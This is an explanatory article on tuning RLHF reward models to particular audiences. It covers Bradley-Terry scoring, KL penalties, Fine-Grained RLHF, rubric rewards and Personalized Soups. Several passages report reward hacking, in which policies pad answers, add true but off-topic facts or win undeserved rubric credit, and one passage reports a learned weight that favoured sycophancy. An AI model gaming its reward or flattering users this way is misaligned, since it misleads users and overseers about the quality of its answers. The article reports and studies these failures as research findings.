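# Tuning reward models to fit language model behaviour to particular users

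## Reward models and what it means to tune one for an audience

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's answers, as a substitute for a human judge. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the language model is adjusted to produce answers that score higher. Developers can therefore change the language model's behaviour by changing the reward model. For example, they can influence how long its answers are, how much knowledge they assume, and whether they give a solution or only a hint.

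Developers usually pool the judgements of many people, train one reward model on them, and use it for everybody. Tuning a reward model for an audience means making its score reflect what suits a particular readership, a class of pupils, or a single person. The main difficulty is that a language model can learn to please its audience without helping them.

RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as now one part of a longer process, alongside training on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. RLHF still deals largely with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify, and audiences tend to differ on both.

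### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one a person chose. Developers collect comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to language models, labellers picked the best of four texts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI developed InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A single ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

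The reward model is usually itself a language model with a different final layer, which outputs one number where the original predicted the next word. To turn choices into numbers, developers rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference in their scores:

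P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the reward model gives a two-sentence answer a score of 2 and a five-paragraph answer a score of 1, the difference is 1, and the formula predicts that a person will choose the short answer about 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, since only the difference matters, so a score on its own means very little. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

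Training fits the model's predictions to the recorded choices. For each pair, the developer computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the person in the example chose the short answer, the loss is 0.31; if they chose the long one, it is 1.31. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the other's, and the adjustment is larger when the prediction was badly wrong. Over many thousands of pairs, answers with features that people tend to choose come to receive higher scores.

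This recipe has barely changed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) applies it to a reward model with 72 billion parameters, and *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) to models of about half a billion to two billion parameters that score tutors' replies to pupils' mistakes. The formula has no term for the subject matter or for who made the choices.

In the InstructGPT project, two labellers agreed about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues divided the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the remaining group with 69.6%. The reward model therefore transferred fairly well to new labellers, but much disagreement remained. Some of it was presumably carelessness and some of it real difference in taste. The two are hard to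 separate in this data because, to save money, the project had only one contractor label most of the comparisons.

### From a score to a trained language model

In the reinforcement learning step, the language model being trained (the policy) answers a prompt, and the reward model scores the answer. The algorithm then makes the words of high-scoring answers more likely and those of low-scoring answers less likely, and this repeats with new prompts. The effect can be large. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

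The policy does not chase the score alone. Developers subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as:

objective = average score − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities for different answers have moved from the starting model's, and the developer sets β, the weight of the KL penalty. A smaller β weakens the penalty, so a given difference in score changes the policy's behaviour more. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, which the starting model gives equally often, and their scores differ by 1. The policy that maximises the objective multiplies the odds of the better-scoring answer by e^(1/β), so it gives that answer 73% of the time when β is 1 and 98% of the time when β is 0.25.

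Developers need the penalty because the reward model's score only approximates the standard it is meant to represent. Reward hacking occurs when a policy exploits errors in the score to earn more reward without improving its answers by that standard. For example, if the reward model overrates length, the policy may learn to pad every reply.

The penalty limits this problem without removing it, and Lambert regards some over-optimisation as unavoidable whenever the reward is a learned model. He cites an experiment in which Bai and colleagues (2022) split a set of preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and tracked its score on the other. At around 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. This check is useful but limited, because both halves came from the same pool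 of data and a bias common to the raters would have raised both scores.

A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy further. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N answers to the same prompt and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This takes N times as much generation for each reply, but it leaves the policy's parameters unchanged, so a developer can serve two users with one policy and two reward models.

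### What one shared reward model loses

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple example to show the problem that arises when people disagree. A subjective question has two candidate answers, and 51% of the audience prefer one while 49% prefer the other. A system that cannot tell its users apart can always give the majority's answer, which leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, or it can give each answer as often as people prefer it, which leaves all users unhappy about half the time. A system that knew what the person asking liked could satisfy everyone.

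To predict the 51/49 split in this example, a Bradley-Terry reward model needs a score gap of only 0.04. If everyone were indifferent between the two answers, it would learn a gap of zero, which is almost the same. The strong feelings on both sides cancel out, and the scores don't show that they existed. Reinforcement learning can then make matters worse. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is as low as 0.01, the best policy gives the majority's answer 98% of the time. Best-of-N would choose that answer whenever both were among the candidates.

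Barreto and colleagues state the general point as an inequality. Choosing an answer after learning who the user is does at least as well, on average, as choosing one beforehand. In the 51/49 case, if each person's preference is firm, the share of satisfied users rises from 51% to 100%. That is an upper limit, since it assumes that the system knows each person's preference without error. When people agree, there is no gain, and they show that a reward model that distinguishes between users may then need more data to become equally accurate.

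So the value of tuning depends on how much users disagree, which varies a great deal. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a majority vote matched each user's own choices. For five people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, it matched between 81% and 87% of the time, which leaves fairly little to gain from tuning. For eight simulated users in a synthetic dataset, the range was 33% to 93%, and 33% is worse than a coin toss. Simulated users may disagree more sharply than real ones, but summarising a post also leaves less room for taste than a task such as giving advice.

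### Three ways of fitting a model to an audience

The easiest way to tune a reward model for an audience is for a developer to set the reward weights. The developer splits the reward into named qualities, such as accuracy and brevity, and decides how much each one counts in the total. For readers who want short answers, the developer gives brevity more weight. This method doesn't require asking the readers anything, so the result depends on how well the developer understands what they want.

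A developer can instead collect preference pairs from a group's members and train a reward model on them. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) suggested a similar approach, in which users could condition models on the preferences of different groups or adapt models to them. This replaces the developer's guess with evidence, but someone still has to decide who belongs to the group, and its members disagree among themselves. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, gives a hypothetical case of two equal-sized subgroups, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two rates still matches the overall rate of 50%. Dividing people more finely would expose the error, but each division leaves fewer observations per group, and eventually the differences between groups may be only noise.

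At the finest level, a reward model is tuned to an individual. In the notation of Dong and colleagues, a shared reward model computes r(x, y), a score for answer y to prompt x, while a personalised reward model computes r(x, y, u), where u identifies the user. The same answer can then score high for one person and low for another. Few people will make thousands of comparisons between answers, so data on each user is scarce. Most methods therefore also use data from other users, for instance by learning a common set of reward features from everyone and only their relative importance from the individual.

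More familiar ways of adapting a language model leave the reward unchanged. An instruction in a prompt ("answer in two sentences") changes the text that the model reads. This takes little effort and has an immediate effect, but it works only as well as earlier training has taught the model to follow such instructions, and it stops working once the text is no longer in the model's input. Stored memory automates this by saving facts about the user and inserting them into later prompts. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model may respond strongly but inaccurately to such information, for example by exaggerating a stereotype attached to a demographic label.

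Supervised fine-tuning changes the model's parameters by training it to imitate example answers, predicting them word by word. Lambert explains that RLHF works on whole answers and teaches the model which are better and which kinds to avoid, whereas fine-tuning gives it one specific answer to copy. A developer with fifty excellent short answers can fine-tune on them, while one who knows only that readers keep choosing the shorter of two answers can start building a reward model from those choices.

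A user profile is stored information about a user, such as a short description or a list of past questions. It can be unclear whether using one counts as memory or as tuning the reward. If the system gives the profile only to the policy, as context, it is a form of memory and the reward stays the same for everyone. If the reward model receives it too, the profile changes what counts as a good answer.

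### What an audience prefers and what benefits it

A pupil solving 3x + 5 = 20 for homework might be shown two replies, one giving the solution, "x = 5", and the other a hint to work out what to subtract from both sides. The pupil wants to be finished and picks the solution. A reward model trained on many such choices will learn to score solutions above hints, and a policy trained against it will give solutions. If maths teachers judged the same pairs, they would often choose the hint, and the same formula would produce a model that gives hints. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the general point that the source of the labels, whether ordinary annotators, experts, other AI systems or automatic checks, determines which distinctions a reward model can learn.

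This is a different problem from reward hacking. The reward model has measured the pupil's preference correctly, and the policy has satisfied it. The mistake, if there is one, was to choose that preference as the target. Personalisation is a good remedy for the 51/49 problem, but it doesn't help here and could do harm, because a reward model that predicts this pupil's choices more accurately will reward finished homework more reliably.

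Experts should not always overrule users. A pupil who has already solved the equation and wants to check the result is well served by "x = 5". An adult who asks for short answers probably knows best how much they want to read. A teacher choosing between two replies is also only predicting which one will help, and can be wrong. How much the replies users prefer differ from the ones that help them depends on the audience and what it is trying to do.

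Commercial incentives can widen the gap. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that companies buying access to a model may not be aiming at its users' well-being, and gave the example of a company that wants users to spend as much time as possible on its platform. A reward based on time spent would serve that company. But Wu and Bodhwani note that engagement is not necessarily endorsement, and people can return daily to something they would rather use less.

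Asking the audience which of two models it prefers cannot show whether a model benefits them, because the answer is another preference. Evidence of benefit has to come from something other than the choices that trained the reward model. For the pupil, an obvious test is whether they can solve the next equation without the tutor. An equivalent test is much harder to identify for a reader who wants short answers or a person who talks to a chatbot every evening.

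## Fine-Grained RLHF: three reward models with adjustable weights

Setting reward weights is the easiest way to fit a model to an audience, but it requires a reward with separate parts. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) combined three reward models, which scored relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, in a method they called Fine-Grained RLHF. By changing the weight of one reward model, they trained language models that wrote shorter or longer answers.

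Fine-Grained RLHF is fine-grained in two ways. An ordinary reward model gives one score to a whole answer, but Fine-Grained RLHF scores segments of the answer, such as sentences, so the policy gets feedback on where it went wrong. It also uses a separate reward model for each type of error, so the feedback identifies the kind of mistake. A developer could use either feature without the other, but only the separate reward models provide weights to adjust.

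In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model answers that it takes longer, which is false, and then adds that water boils at a lower temperature there, which is true. An ordinary reward model might give the whole answer a single score of −0.35. Under Fine-Grained RLHF, the first sentence gets 0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality, the second gets 0.3 and 0.5, and the whole answer gets 0.3 for completeness.

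### How annotators marked errors

The main experiment used ambiguous factual questions, each with a few Wikipedia passages from which the model had to write its answer. Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy, T5-large (about 770 million parameters), on 1,000 human-written answers. They then asked 15 crowd workers, chosen through a qualifying test, to check its answers to other questions.

The workers highlighted each stretch of text that contained an error and named the type of error. One type covered irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, and another covered facts that the passages contradicted or did not support. Workers also listed any information missing from the answer, and rewrote the answer to fix all these problems. This took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing four answers in pairs.

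Two workers seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed much more often about larger units. In a sample of 300 answers, they gave the same verdict on relevance for 83% of sub-sentences (the parts of a sentence between commas or semicolons), on factual errors for 92% of sentences, and on completeness for 85% of whole answers. Wu and colleagues therefore scored relevance by sub-sentence, factuality by sentence and completeness by answer.

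The instructions also defined relevance. Workers saw a reference answer written by another person, and background information counted as relevant if that answer included it. The reference answers averaged about 65 words, so they included a fair amount of background. Someone who wanted a one-sentence answer would count less of it as relevant. Changing the weight on relevance changes how much this definition counts but not the definition itself.

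The team trained three small reward models on these annotations. The relevance model gives a sub-sentence +1 if it detects no error and −1 if it detects one. The factuality model does the same for each sentence, with the passages as input. The completeness model gives the whole answer a single score. The team trained it on pairs of answers with the Bradley-Terry formula, ranking higher the answer that covered more of the information in the worker's corrected version.

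### How the rewards add up

The paper's Equation 1 combines the three scores with the usual KL penalty:

rₜ = Σₖ Σⱼ 1(t = Tⱼᵏ) · wₖ · Rₖ(x, y, j) − β · log [P(aₜ | sₜ) / P_init(aₜ | sₜ)]

- rₜ is the reward for token number t of the answer, a token being a word or a piece of one.
- k identifies the reward model (1 for relevance, 2 for factuality, 3 for completeness), and j numbers the segments that this model scores.
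- Tⱼᵏ is the position of the last token in segment j. The term 1(t = Tⱼᵏ) equals 1 at that position and 0 everywhere else, so the policy receives each segment's score when the segment ends.
- Rₖ(x, y, j) is the score that reward model k gives to segment j of answer y to prompt x.
- wₖ is the weight of reward model k.
- The last term is the KL penalty, weighted by β as before. Here it applies to each token separately, comparing the probabilities that the current policy, P, and the starting model, P_init, give to token aₜ after the preceding text sₜ.

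Suppose a policy can give a long answer or a short one. The long answer has two accurate sentences, which break into five sub-sentences, two relevant and three not. Its relevance scores sum to −1 and its factuality scores to +2, and its completeness score is 0.3. The short answer is one accurate sentence with two relevant sub-sentences, so it has +2 for relevance and +1 for factuality, but its completeness score is −0.3. With factuality weighted 0.5 and completeness 0.3, and leaving out the penalty, the totals are:

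| | Relevance weight 0.2 | Relevance weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Long answer | −0.2 + 1.0 + 0.09 = 0.89 | −0.4 + 1.0 + 0.09 = 0.69 |
| Short answer | 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.09 = 0.81 | 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.09 = 1.21 |

The long answer wins at the lower weight and the short answer wins at the higher one, with a tie at about 0.23. The scores each reward model gives the two answers do not change with the weight.

The same arithmetic explains how the relevance weight can control length. Every accurate sentence earns 0.5 for factuality, even if it is irrelevant. If the policy adds an accurate sentence with two irrelevant sub-sentences, it gains 0.5 and loses twice the relevance weight. Ignoring completeness, the net change in reward is −0.3 at a weight of 0.4, −0.1 at 0.3 and +0.1 at 0.2, so at the lowest weight the policy is rewarded for padding an answer with true but unnecessary background.

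### What changing one weight did

Wu and colleagues trained a policy at each of these three relevance weights, keeping factuality at 0.5 and completeness at 0.3.

| Relevance weight | Average length | Sub-sentences with no relevance error | Sentences with no factual error | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 99 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 110 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 |

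The error rates and completeness scores come from the same reward models that trained the policies, so it is unsurprising that relevance rose with its weight. The team also read the answers to 30 questions and found the expected pattern in 24.

The fall in accuracy is more interesting because people who ask for shorter answers don't want less accurate ones. Part of the fall occurred because the shorter answers had less background copied from the passages. That background was usually correct, whereas over 80% of the factual errors that workers had marked were in direct answers to the question. If sentences were about equally long in all three settings, the difference in background would account for roughly two-thirds of the gap between 76% and 86%, and the rest would be a real loss of accuracy.

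The "short" answers were also short only by comparison. The policy with the highest relevance weight answered a question about when the French joined the American Revolution by copying out three sentences, the last about help from Spain and the Dutch Republic. The paper also compares answers from ChatGPT and a Fine-Grained RLHF policy to a question about when the Rams, an American football team, moved to St. Louis. ChatGPT answered in one sentence, while the trained policy first explained what the Rams are and reached the move in its fourth sentence. Wu and colleagues considered ChatGPT's answers deficient because they lacked background. That is correct by the standard in their instructions, but many readers would surely prefer ChatGPT's answers.

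### Competition between the reward models

During training with all three reward models, the factuality score rose steadily. Relevance rose for about 250 steps and then declined, while completeness fell at first and then recovered. Wu and colleagues describe the reward models as competing, because background information that makes an answer more complete tends to make it less relevant.

They then trained policies with one reward model removed. Without the relevance model, the average answer length rose from 102 to 179 and the proportion of relevant sub-sentences fell from 52% to 25%, because the policy copied large parts of the passages. Without the factuality model, the average length fell to 78 and answers became more relevant, but the proportion of accurate sentences fell from 83% to 64%. Removing the completeness model had a milder effect. The average length fell to 94, and answers left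 out more of the relevant information.

One question in these runs was how much it cost to raise the Costa Concordia, a cruise ship that capsized off Italy in 2012. The policy trained without the factuality model generated a one-sentence answer putting the cost at about $2 billion. This was wrong, because in the passage that figure covers the whole disaster, including compensation for victims and scrapping the ship. But it was the most direct of the four policies' answers, and a reader who liked short answers and had not seen the passage might well have chosen it.

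### Comparison with ordinary RLHF

The team also trained a policy by ordinary RLHF, using one reward model and the same workers' overall preferences. The workers then compared answers to 200 test questions. They rated Fine-Grained RLHF better overall in 30.5% of cases (61) and worse in 24.5% (49), with ties in the rest. This margin could easily be due to chance. The evidence is firmer for completeness, on which Fine-Grained RLHF won 19.5% of comparisons and lost 9.5%. The workers also found fewer factual errors and less irrelevance or repetition in its answers. Compared with the starting model, ordinary RLHF also reduced factual errors, but it increased irrelevance and repetition.

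The completeness model picked the better of two answers 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the overall preference model and 50% for guessing. Wu and colleagues conclude that a specific quality is easier to judge than overall merit, and their workers did agree with each other more often about specific errors. The two accuracies are not fully comparable, though, because an automatic procedure constructed the completeness pairs, while people chose directly between the answers in the preference pairs. The 57.2% is also well below the 72.4% that Ouyang and colleagues reported for InstructGPT's reward models, so ordinary RLHF had a weak reward model to learn from in this study.

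The other two reward models classified single segments, with 69.6% accuracy for relevance and 77.8% for factuality. The researchers examined 20 of the relevance model's mistakes, and all of them concerned background information. The model rarely misjudged direct answers. Readers' preferences are also likely to differ most over background information.

A separate experiment tested scoring by segment on its own. GPT-2 large, another small model, continued prompts that often lead to toxic text, and an automatic toxicity detector supplied the reward. The researchers measured the toxicity of the most toxic of four continuations for each prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with one score per text, and 0.081 after training with a score for each sentence. Scoring by sentence also reduced toxicity in fewer training steps. This is good evidence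 that locating errors helps a policy learn, but the experiment rewarded only one quality, so there were no weights to adjust.

These experiments demonstrate a mechanism for tuning a model to an audience, but only on policies with under a billion parameters. Each setting of the weights needed its own training run of about 15 hours on two processors, so a user could not adjust the model instantly. Personalized Soups, a later method, avoids this by merging separately trained models. No readers who wanted short answers took part, and the same workers supplied the training data and judged the results.

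Wu and colleagues suggest that this kind of control would be particularly valuable in educational tools. They did not build such a tool, and none of their three rewards measures learning. A tutor that gave a pupil the full solution to a homework problem could score well for relevance, accuracy and completeness.

### From trained reward models to written criteria

In 2025 and 2026, many researchers replaced the separately trained reward models with rubrics. A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading an answer, usually applied by a language model called an LLM judge. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives each prompt its own criteria and weights. In one version, the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of these verdicts, rescaled so that rewards are comparable across prompts with different rubrics. In another, the judge gives the answer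 a single score based on the whole rubric.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the general formula as a weighted sum of scores, much like the first part of Equation 1. It also cites technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as signs that large developers now use similar criteria in training. Rubrics are attractive because a developer can add a quality by writing a sentence, whereas adding a fourth quality to the 2023 system would have meant collecting thousands more annotations and training another reward model.

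Later results on scoring by segment are mixed. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) reports that a sentence-level reward model beat a whole-answer one by 2.7% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. But in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), rewards for each sentence or each token generally did no better than a single reward for the answer, and only a different division into segments helped. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) applies the idea to training for reasoning, adding a factuality score averaged over the reasoning steps to a reward for the correct final answer.

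Later work has used many more criteria. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) derived 329 criteria from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, which describes how the models should behave. They used 89 of these in experiments with three models of 12 to 20 billion parameters. Because 89 weights are too many to choose sensibly by hand, they had each model rank candidate answers according to the constitution, then calculated the weights that best predicted its rankings. They then changed a few weights, used the new reward to select the best candidate answer to each prompt, and fine-tuned the model on the selected answers.

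The changes had the intended effects. Moving weight from liberal to conservative arguments made the models' answers more conservative, even on political topics absent from the training data. A higher weight on fulfilling requests made answers more helpful, but also more harmful when the request was dangerous. The political weight had little effect on harmfulness, so the two adjustments were largely separate. In the 2023 experiment, by contrast, changing one weight moved all three scores. This difference probably has more to do with the qualities chosen than with the method, since relevance and completeness conflict in almost any answer, whereas few requests are both political and dangerous.

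Explicit weights also make a reward easier to inspect. For one of the three models, the calculation gave a positive weight to sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering a user who should be corrected), although the constitution discourages it. Gaebler and colleagues could see this weight and replace it with a penalty, which substantially reduced the behaviour.

### When the weights do not work as intended

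Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used almost the same three qualities as the 2023 experiment on a model ten times the size, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. At Meta, they built an automatic checker that splits an answer into T separate claims and counts the number, F, that a web search supports. Their reward for a properly formatted answer is:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to the starting model's, otherwise 0)

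The first part rewards accuracy, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. The developer sets λ and μ. The table gives averages over six tests. Its last column shows how often GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

| Detail weight λ | Relevance weight μ | Supported claims, % | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to starting model |
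|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7% |

With no weight on relevance, the policy raised its score by adding true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early run, when a model was asked who Leon Wildes was, it said he was an immigration attorney and then added many correct facts about immigration law. The policy in the 2023 experiment had done something similar without its relevance model. With relevance included, the developers could use λ to choose between focused and detailed answers, although irrelevant material began to return when λ was 0.1.

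An independent team, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), had trouble reproducing these gains in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. They retrained the system with a tenth of the original training steps. On biographies, the proportion of supported claims rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number per answer fell. A run this short cannot refute the original result. But they also found that the reward still rose with the number of true, off-topic claims, because the accuracy term outweighed the relevance term. They also tested four other methods of improving factuality, and in a common test none of the five substantially improved on the untrained model.

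Weights can also fail because of the training algorithm. Many developers now use GRPO, which generates a group of answers to each prompt and rescales their total rewards by the group's average and spread. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this discards information. With two answers and two yes-or-no rewards, if one answer earns neither reward, the rescaled values are 0.71 and −0.71 whether the other answer earns one reward or both. The paper's remedy is to rescale each reward separately before adding them up.

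They also found that when one quality is much easier to achieve than another, the policy tends to optimise for the easy one almost regardless of the weights. It worked better to give the easy reward only when the policy's score on the harder quality passed a threshold. For an audience that wants short answers, a developer could reward brevity only when the answer is accurate. That might have prevented some of the loss of accuracy in the 2023 experiment, where the two rewards were simply added together.

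Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object to adding up the verdicts on separate criteria, because answers that meet quite different criteria can receive the same total. They instead estimate one underlying quality from the pattern of verdicts, using a statistical model of the kind used to score exams, and report a gain of 1.7 points over standard GRPO. The approach assumes that all the criteria reflect the same quality, so it seems less useful for choosing between brevity and detail, which do not.

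Training with a rubric can also lead to reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions and compared the training judge's verdicts with those of three stronger models. With a weak training judge, the policy increasingly received credit it did not deserve. In medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

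Even with a better judge, the trained model's answers became more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant. Judges who applied the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who rated overall quality without it preferred the original. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because the rubrics mostly listed things an answer should contain, so the policy was rewarded for including more. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a policy to exploit a fixed list but cannot make up for criteria missing from the rubric.

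Rubrics do not always lead to longer answers. In an experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) that used experts' criteria for following complex instructions, the average answer shortened by a third, from 1,097 tokens to 733. Style and format improved most, while some factual criteria remained unmet. Someone who wants brief answers would need to check the facts to know whether this apparent success was real.

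This line of work has only suggested education as an application. Gaebler and colleagues mention a tutoring assistant that puts learning ahead of a student's request as one possible use of their method, but they did not train one. A judge could check a tutor's reply for hints and penalise it for giving away the solution. But the reply alone would not show whether the student had learned anything, so some later work rewards a tutor for how well a simulated student performs afterwards.

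## Personalized Soups: one model for each combination of preferences

Fine-Grained RLHF needs a new training run for every set of reward weights, and the number of sets grows quickly. If readers choose between two options on each of three qualities, there are eight combinations, and with ten qualities there are 1,024. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) states that serving N sets of weights takes N training runs and N copies of the model.

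*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) avoids most of these runs by training one policy for each preference, then averaging the parameters of whichever policies a user wants to combine.

### Six policies for eight combinations

The preferences came in three opposed pairs:

| Dimension | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | A primary school pupil could follow it | Only a PhD student in the field could follow it |
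| Informativeness | Concise | Full, with all the background |
| Style | Friendly and funny | Unfriendly |

The starting model was Tulu-7B, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. For 10,000 prompts, a larger Tulu model, given a preference in its instructions, wrote pairs of answers, and GPT-4 chose the answer that matched the preference better. The data therefore record how GPT-4 interpreted a one-sentence description rather than any actual reader's taste. Training on pairs of suitable answers alone gave less robust results, so the team also trained the reward model to rank suitable answers above neutral ones, and neutral ones above unsuitable ones.

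They then trained six policies by reinforcement learning, one per preference. Each run changed only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to the original model. For a reader who wants simple, concise and friendly answers, the system combines three of the policies, parameter by parameter:

merged policy = w₁ × (simple) + w₂ × (concise) + w₃ × (friendly), where w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

With equal weights, a parameter that is 0.10, 0.16 and 0.13 in the three policies becomes 0.13 in the merged one. These weights apply to finished policies, whereas those in Equation 1 apply to rewards during training. The merged policy is the same size as each of the three, so it answers as quickly.

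With eight combinations, the method saves only two runs, but it saves more as preferences are added. When Jang and colleagues added two more styles, sassy and sarcastic, the number of combinations doubled to 16 and they needed only two more runs. With ten two-way choices, the method would need 20 runs instead of 1,024.

### Comparison with prompting and multi-objective training

The simplest alternative was to state the three preferences in a prompt to the original Tulu-7B. A stronger alternative, multi-objective training, trained a single policy on all eight combinations. Each prompt named the combination, and the reward was the average of the three scores. This takes only one training run, but the developer has to repeat it whenever someone adds a preference.

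Judges compared answers on each of the three preferences, and the answer that did better overall won. GPT-4 made 400 comparisons with each alternative, and crowd workers made 240.

| Personalized Soups against | Judge | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | GPT-4 | 176 | 144 | 80 | 55.0% |
| Prompting | Crowd workers | 92 | 75 | 73 | 55.1% |
| Multi-objective training | GPT-4 | 174 | 154 | 72 | 53.0% |
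| Multi-objective training | Crowd workers | 67 | 86 | 87 | 43.8% |

The paper's summary table gives 62.5% for the crowd workers' comparison with prompting, but its counts for the eight combinations work out to the 55.1% shown here. Any of these four margins could be due to chance. GPT-4 and the crowd workers also disagreed about which method was best overall, so it is safest to conclude that averaging did about as well as multi-objective training. With 16 combinations, Personalized Soups won 59.1% of decided comparisons against a retrained multi-objective policy, but only GPT-4 judged those. A current model presumably follows a request for short, friendly answers much better than Tulu-7B did, so the margin over prompting is a poor guide to what a developer would gain today.

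None of the six preferences concerned accuracy. When asked whether a banana is a fruit or a herb, the merged policy for simple, concise and sassy answers replied that it was neither. The one for simple, informative and sassy answers added that the ancient Greeks and Romans hid love messages in bananas. A small model might have made these mistakes even without merging, but a judge who considered only the three stated preferences could still have rated both answers highly. The opposed preferences also exaggerate how much people differ. Dong and colleagues, who later used the dataset as a test, found some disagreement among its simulated users on every pair of answers.

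### Why averaging parameters can work

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks trained separately from scratch usually produces a network that performs poorly. In *Rewarded soups*, published a few months before Personalized Soups, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) argued that fine-tuned models avoid this problem because they share a starting point. Fine-tuning moves the parameters only a short distance, over which a network's output changes roughly in proportion to its parameters. Averaging the parameters of two models then has nearly the same effect as averaging their predictions.

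The method depends on linear mode connectivity, which means that the merged policy must score at least the weighted average of the separate policies' scores on every reward. If one policy scores 8 for completeness and another scores 4, a policy that merges them with equal weights must score at least 6.

Rame and colleagues also worked out a simplified case in which each reward falls with the squared distance from its own best parameters, θᵢ:

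Rᵢ(θ) = Rᵢ(θᵢ) − ηᵢ‖θ − θᵢ‖²

Here ηᵢ sets how steeply reward i falls. If the user gives reward i a weight of μᵢ, the best parameters for the weighted total are:

θ = Σ μᵢηᵢθᵢ / Σ μᵢηᵢ

This is an average of the separate optima, so in this case merging can produce the same policy as a new training run. But the averaging weights may differ from the reward weights. If a user values two rewards equally but one falls three times as steeply away from its optimum, the best mixture is 75% of that reward's policy and 25% of the other's. Real rewards are less regular, and Rame and colleagues present the general claim as a working hypothesis.

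They tested it on LLaMA-7B with one reward model for the completeness of a summary and another for its factual accuracy. They varied the mixture of two policies and compared the resulting trade-offs with those from many separate training runs. On a measure of shortfall from an ideal point, where lower is better, averaging scored 0.367 for news stories and separate training scored 0.340. For Reddit posts, the scores were 1.176 and 1.186. The method still worked when they doubled the length of training.

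Averaging works less well when rewards conflict strongly. In image captioning, separate training did better than averaging when one of the two rewards was METEOR, a measure of caption quality that conflicted with the others. Rame and colleagues suggest that opposed rewards push the parameters too far apart to average safely. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) warns that merging policies that differ too much can produce one that performs poorly on every objective.

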